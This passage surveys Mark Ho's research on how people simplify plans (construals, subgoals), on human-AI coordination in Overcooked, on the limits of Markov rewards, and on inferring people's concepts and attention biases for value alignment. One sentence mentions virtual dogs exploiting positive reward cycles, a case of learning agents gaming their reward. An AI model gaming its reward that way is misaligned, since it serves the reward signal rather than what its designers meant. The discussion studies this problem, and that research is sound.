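Here |π| is the length of the route and t is how long the planning takes. The best subgoals give the highest total score, averaged over all the journeys a person might have to make. They depend on how she plans. If she searches systematically outwards from her starting point, aiming for the midpoint first saves work. If she wanders at random, a subgoal makes things worse, because she might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

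Correa and colleagues compared several theories of how people choose subgoals on all 11,117 connected networks of eight points, then tested people on 30 of them. The 806 participants practised travelling around one network and then said which point they would visit on the way from one place to another. Among the theories that explain subgoals by their purpose, the one based on how much computation planning takes predicted the answers best. In that theory, the planner searches to a limited depth and goes deeper after each failure.

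A simpler rule did better still. It favours points with high "betweenness", which often lie on the shortest route between two others. The researchers suggest that people may use something like betweenness to approximate the full calculation, although measuring it exactly would require knowing all the shortest routes. The subgoals people named had a small but real link to the routes they took. When people could choose between equally short routes, the one they took passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, against 70.5% by chance.

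The structure of a plan is hard to recover from a list of actions. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) therefore had participants write short programs that produced the actions, so the researchers could read the structure from the programs.

### The just-in-time objection

Ho and colleagues did not test a comparable shortcut for finding construals. To calculate the theory's predictions, their computer made a plan for every possible combination of obstacles (128 in a maze with seven) and tried each plan in the real maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) argue in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that nobody could save effort this way. They reason that a person has to consider what happens in the full scene to find out exactly what an obstacle is worth, which is more work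 than planning with every obstacle from the start.

In their alternative, a person starts with almost nothing in mind and adds details as she needs them. The player in the invented maze first imagines walking straight to the goal. At each imagined step, she checks the screen for obstacles. When she reaches the long wall, she adds it to her mental picture and plans again from there. If the new route is clear, she reaches the goal with only the wall in mind. This is the same construal that the table of values picks out, but she has found it without comparing alternatives. In the model, she can also forget obstacles she has not needed for a while.

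The two accounts make different predictions about some obstacles. Suppose a northern and a southern route look equally short, but an obstacle blocks the northern one near its end. Under value-guided construal, everyone should keep the obstacle in mind, because ignoring it could lead to a bad plan. But only people who happen to imagine going north will notice it under the just-in-time model.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's data and found that their model correlated better than Ho's with people's responses on all nine measures. They then tested both models on a different task, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles.

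| Task and measure | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's critical mazes, recall | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ho's first mazes, mouse-tracking | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Ho's critical mazes, mouse-tracking | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Falling ball, recall | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Falling ball, scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The difference in recall for the mazes is small, and the two models' predictions there correlate at 0.95. The gap in the mouse-tracking studies is much wider. People began those studies without seeing any obstacles, so they had to look before they could know which ones to ignore. Someone searching step by step will uncover whatever lies along the routes she considers, including obstacles that don't matter.

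The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues showed 50 people scenes in which the ball was sure to hit a certain obstacle but would have landed in the same place without it. In other scenes, the ball would hit an obstacle only about half the time, but hitting it changed where the ball landed. A person who kept only useful details should have remembered the second type of obstacle better, but people remembered the first type better.

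Ho and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in the *Nature* paper. They wrote that their procedure was a way to derive ideal predictions, not a description of the mental process, and they left the question of how people find good construals to later research. This is a fair answer to the objection about the amount of computation required. A theory can specify which construal is best without explaining how anyone finds it, and the just-in-time model could be one of the ways people get close.

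It does not address the falling-ball result, which concerns what people remember, not how they came to remember it. Ho and colleagues had concluded that people balance complexity and usefulness optimally, but in the ball task people kept a detail that made no difference to the outcome. Value-guided construal can be defended on the grounds that the task involves predicting rather than planning, and that Chen and colleagues had to devise their own measure of usefulness to apply the theory to it. A maze experiment built around the same contrast would be a fairer test.

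The just-in-time model also covers only a narrow range of situations so far. In both tasks, the whole scene stays in view, only one object moves, and obstacles matter only when that object comes close to them. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to rely partly on construals they have learned. For example, someone crossing her home town can recall a few useful landmarks before she imagines any turns.

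### Where people look

Another group has found that the layout of a maze affects what people notice, beyond what would help them plan. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two of Ho's data sets and ran a new study with 35 people, using an eye-tracker to check that they kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. A person who was aware of one obstacle was more likely to be aware of its nearest neighbours, even after the researchers allowed for how relevant each one was. Attention seems to spread across an area, including things near its target.

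People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues modelled the spread of attention by averaging the original prediction for each obstacle with those for any neighbours within three squares. This improved the fit in all three data sets, though in the new study the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

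These findings fit the view that value-guided construal is a standard from which people deviate systematically. The researchers suggest that attention may limit what a person considers before they start to simulate routes step by step, as in the just-in-time model.

People finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal, a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that a better construal leads to better planning. The researchers suspect that other features of the mazes, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affected both speed and awareness. The mazes were also easy enough that people solved 95% of them within 20 seconds and with little deviation from the best route, so a poor construal had few chances to hurt performance.

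## From Berkeley to NYU: using models of people to build and align AI

Ho's experiments at Brown involved learners taught by a person, and at Berkeley he worked on programs that have to act alongside people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) examined whether a program that learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself can also play it with people. Ho co-wrote the paper with Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah, Thomas Griffiths, Sanjit Seshia, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan.

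This training method, called self-play, had already produced programs that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. An opponent's mistake in those games only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program's plan depends on a perfect partner. The researchers used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for shared points. Self-play produced programs with rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their strategies usually relied on everyone going round the same way, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

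The researchers also trained a program with a model that imitated recorded human players. In a test with 60 people, this program did better than the self-play programs in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people adjusted to how the self-play programs played.

Carroll and his co-authors raised another possible explanation. An imitation of a person behaves more erratically than a copy of the program, so training with it may simply have exposed the program to more situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one program on many kitchens. Later work supports this explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, attribute most failures with new partners in this game to situations missing from training, and conclude that the game is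 a poor test of coordination. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers using the game. They trained a program with varied artificial partners in many computer-generated kitchens, without human data. Their method scored highest of six in tests with 73 people. None of the six involved training with a model of human players, so the study doesn't show whether adding one would have helped.

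Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, made a more general case to robotics engineers. They describe engineers who ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, ready to plug into a control system, and are disappointed to hear that there isn't one. An engineer needs a forward model, which predicts what a person will do from their goals and beliefs, and an inverse model, which infers those goals and beliefs from the person's actions. The engineer also needs to know how people will interpret the machine, because they will change their behaviour in response to it.

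Ho and Griffiths think a useful forward model must be accurate and apply to situations nobody has tested. They expect machine learning to help with accuracy. In a data set of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, a neural network predicted people's decisions better than any existing psychological theory. A model that combined the classic theories did equally well with much less data. For new situations, they consider resource rationality more promising.

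### What rewards can express

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function can describe what a person wants. Many researchers go further and accept the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) examines this hypothesis mathematically. Ho wrote it with David Abel, Will Dabney, Anna Harutyunyan, Michael Littman, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh. According to Ho's CV, the paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which received 9,122 submissions.

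In one version of the problem, a designer wants a reward function under which every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. The researchers proved that no such function exists for some tasks if the reward can depend only on the current state and action.

A corridor light with a switch at each end shows why. A cleaning robot always passes the first switch and then the second, and it can press each one or leave it alone. The light comes on if the robot presses exactly one switch. The robot cannot see the light, so its state is only which switch it has reached. The designer can choose four numbers: *a* for pressing the first switch, *b* for leaving it, *c* for pressing the second and *d* for leaving it.

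| Policy | Light | Total reward | If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the first, leave the second | On | a + d | 2 |
| Leave the first, press the second | On | b + c | 0 |
| Press both | Off | a + c | 1 |
| Leave both | Off | b + d | 1 |

The two good policies earn a total of a + b + c + d, and so do the two bad ones. If each good policy earned more than each bad one, the good pair would have the larger total, which is impossible. Discounting makes no difference, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by γ in every row.

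The designer can still make one good policy the best, as in the last column, and often that will be enough. But if the first switch jams, a robot with those rewards will leave the second switch alone, because it earns 1 point for doing so, and the corridor will stay dark. The designer wanted a light, but the rewards described only one way of getting it. She could fix this by adding the light to the robot's state, or by making the second reward depend on what the robot did at the first switch. Abel and his co-authors set aside rewards that depend on history, partly because learning from them becomes much harder as the history grows.

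They also found an efficient way to check in advance whether a reward function can express a task. Their algorithm compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single action, and writes each comparison as a linear inequality. If some set of rewards satisfies all the inequalities, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, no suitable reward function exists. The researchers generated random tasks in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks failed this check. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

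These results assume that the designer knows the environment exactly. This assumption matters because the paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues, including Abel and Dabney, re-examined the counterexamples. They showed that a Markov reward function can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about preferences over time.

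### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, place the 2021 result in a wider account of goals, using a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is its form, including the rules for combining it with other goals, and its semantics is the behaviour it calls for. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to start planning from because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

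On this view, rewards are syntax, and their meaning is the ranking of policies they produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward in a task leaves the ranking unchanged. In the corridor, the designer means "either switch, but not both", which Markov rewards cannot express. Temporal logic, which can state conditions about the order of events, and short programs that generate rewards can both express more goals. But as Ho and Griffiths had pointed out, richer descriptions of goals also make it harder to infer a person's goal from her actions.

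The distinction also helps explain how goals combine. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. The best path for each goal bends towards the small cheese. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals before planning a path.

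Positive reward cycles, the loops that the virtual dogs exploited, fit the same account. A runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time, with no penalty for getting slower, earns the most reward by alternating slow and fast days, so the extra reward has changed the meaning of her goal. A matching penalty for slowing down would preserve the original meaning and still give her something to aim for each day.

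The paper offers a framework and a list of open questions but no new experiment. It also overstates the earlier theorem by claiming, in an informal summary, that every finite environment contains a task that Markov rewards cannot express. The 2021 paper proves this only for some environments. In an environment with a single state, for example, a designer can mark any set of actions as acceptable by giving them all the same high reward.

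### Inferring concepts along with values

Even when a reward function can express a person's goal, an observer may infer the wrong one. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Sunayana Rane, Ilia Sucholutsky, Ho and Griffiths give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian understands what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. They argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use, so a machine needs **concept alignment**, a representation of the situation that matches the person's, to work out that person's values. They presented the paper at the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 conference.

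Their model applies Ho's theory of construals in reverse:

$$P(R,\tilde{T}\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde{T})\,P(R,\tilde{T})$$

Here ζ is the route a person takes, R is her reward function, and T̃ is her construal of how the world works. The observer considers every combination of R and T̃ and favours those that would make the route likely. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers only R and assumes that the person plans with T, the true description of the world.

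In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer sees her do this in two towns, and then sees her choose the bakery in a third town where it opens onto the street. If he assumes that she knows the buildings are unlocked, he concludes that she prefers fast food, because he then has to explain only one trip as a mistake instead of two. An observer who allows for different construals can explain all three trips without any mistakes, by inferring that she prefers the bakery but doesn't know the buildings are unlocked.

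Allowing for construals makes preferences harder to infer, though. If all four combinations of preference and knowledge start out equally likely, a single trip to the restaurant past the courtyard rules out just one of them, leaving a one-in-three chance that she prefers the bakery. The observer has to see her in different situations before he can be confident.

Rane and her co-authors simulated cases like this in the notched mazes from Ho's work on rigidity, with the notches standing for unlocked buildings. In the hard case, a person could reach her preferred goal without using notches in only one of three mazes. The standard model was confidently wrong in that case, and the joint model was right. Both models were right in the other three cases.

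The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred. At least 98% answered correctly in the easy cases and 70% in the hard one. People's answers correlated with the joint model's at 0.97 and with the standard model's at 0.76, but there were only four cases, so these figures mostly reflect which model got the hard one right. The instructions had also warned participants that notches are easy to miss, and that a goal might seem out of reach to someone who missed them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can reason about a stranger's construal, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

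The word "prerequisite" is too strong for these results. The joint model works out concepts and values together, and in three of the four cases the standard model found the right values without considering concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, a broader paper that Ho did not co-write, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that concepts have to be aligned before anyone can try to align values. The maze study supports a narrower conclusion, that ignoring a person's concepts can produce serious mistakes about her values. The study's paper also gives a mathematical bound on the possible loss. The bound grows with γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could lead to a large loss when a system plans far ahead.

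### The driver who ignores ice

In **attention-aware inverse planning**, the observer already knows what a person wants and tries to infer what she tends to notice or ignore. Sounak Banerjee, Daphne Cornelisse, Deepak Gopinath, Emily Sumner, Jonathan DeCastro, Guy Rosman, Eugene Vinitsky and Ho developed the method. NeurIPS chose their paper for one of its 688 spotlight presentations in 2025, from 21,575 submissions.

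In the maze studies, people's construals depended on how useful each detail was. Banerjee and colleagues add habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice automatically, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The probability that a driver in situation s plans with the set of objects C is:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(C\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C)+H_{\lambda}(s,C)}$$

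VOR is the value of the construal, as in the mazes. H is the bias, which in the simpler experiments adds a fixed weight λ for each object of a given type. A negative weight for ice makes the driver less likely to think about the ice.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice is worth 5 points to a driver, after subtracting the effort. Without a bias, she notices it 99.3% of the time. With a weight of −10, the value falls to −5, and she notices it 0.7% of the time. If noticing another patch is worth 30 points because it could send her into a parked car, she still almost always notices it with the same weight. A simulated driver in the paper behaved similarly. With a weight of −10, it drove over the first of two ice patches but avoided the second, and with a weight of −100, it drove over both and risked hitting parked cars.

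To estimate the weights from a trip, the researchers choose those that make the driver's actions most likely:

$$\lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda}\sum_{C}\Big[\prod_{t}\pi_{C}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\,\pi_{\lambda}(C\mid s_1)$$

The product in brackets is the probability of everything the driver did if she planned using only the objects in C. The formula multiplies this by the probability that a driver with weights λ would start with construal C, then sums over all possible construals.

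Inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong preferences for this driver, much as it would for the one who turned into the high street on market day. In the researchers' grid world, ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points. A driver who crosses ice between two cones therefore seems to like ice, when she has planned a route that would make sense if the road were dry.

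The researchers tested this with 100 simulated trips by a driver with a weight of −10 for ice. They made the problem easy for inverse reinforcement learning by supplying the true rewards, so it had to estimate only possible bonuses for driving on ice, the discount rate and the amount of random error. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the recovered policy mostly crossed one of them, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose the scene to demonstrate the problem, so the test shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

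They then checked whether their own method could recover biases that they had built into simulated drivers.

| | Grid world | Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers | 1,000 | 215 |
| Scenes | 25 | 10 |
| Trips per driver | 125 | 80, or about 12 minutes of driving |
| Biases | Towards or against ice, cones and parked cars | Three, based on where other vehicles were and how they were moving |
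| What a driver could attend to | Any combination of objects | One other vehicle |
| Result | Good estimates for ice and cones, worse for parked cars | Reliable estimates for all three |

Biases about parked cars were hard to infer because hitting a car lost 100 points, while the biases ranged only from −50 to 50. Drivers with very different biases all paid attention to a parked car in their way, so their behaviour revealed little about those biases. This is a drawback for safety, because the method works least well for biases about the most dangerous objects.

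The Waymo scenes come from the self-driving company's public recordings of real traffic. The researchers picked ten in which failing to notice another vehicle could cause a crash. A neural network that had already learned to drive controlled one car, and the researchers simulated limited attention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. The hidden vehicles stayed in the scene and followed their recorded paths. Using a trained network meant the researchers didn't have to train a new driver for every construal, and estimating one driver's biases took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

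The method estimated the biases of simulated drivers in real traffic. The researchers used the same model to generate the drivers' behaviour and to interpret it, which makes biases much easier to recover than they would be with people. They also assumed that they knew the driver's rewards and which kinds of bias to look for. A real driver might cross the ice because she is late or because she hasn't noticed it. Telling these apart would require inferring both rewards and biases, as Rane and her co-authors did in their small mazes.

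Each simulated driver also kept a single construal for the whole trip. That is a serious simplification, given Chen and colleagues' evidence that people add details as they need them. The model can't represent a driver who notices the ice halfway down the road and brakes. Banerjee and colleagues list modelling construals that change and testing against human behaviour as next steps.

### Ho's stated views on AI safety

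Ho's published comments on AI safety, all made with co-authors, are mostly about machines that misunderstand people. Ho and Griffiths describe the engineer's task as building systems that interact with people effectively and safely. Rane and her co-authors argue that inferring preferences directly from what people do is not enough to align real AI systems. They warn, for example, that people who don't apply for financial support may be unaware that they are eligible rather than uninterested. Banerjee and colleagues present their method as a contribution to safe, interpretable and trustworthy systems.

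Ho has also given talks on similar themes. In October 2019 he spoke about human miscommunication at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in 2022 and 2023 he gave several talks on what cognitive science can offer designers of interactive machine learning. In June 2025 he spoke about representational alignment, which is closely related to concept alignment.

This work addresses one part of the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to understand people. A system could understand a person's goals, concepts and blind spots perfectly and still not act in her interest. Neither these papers nor the titles of Ho's talks up to April 2026 contain a statement on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.
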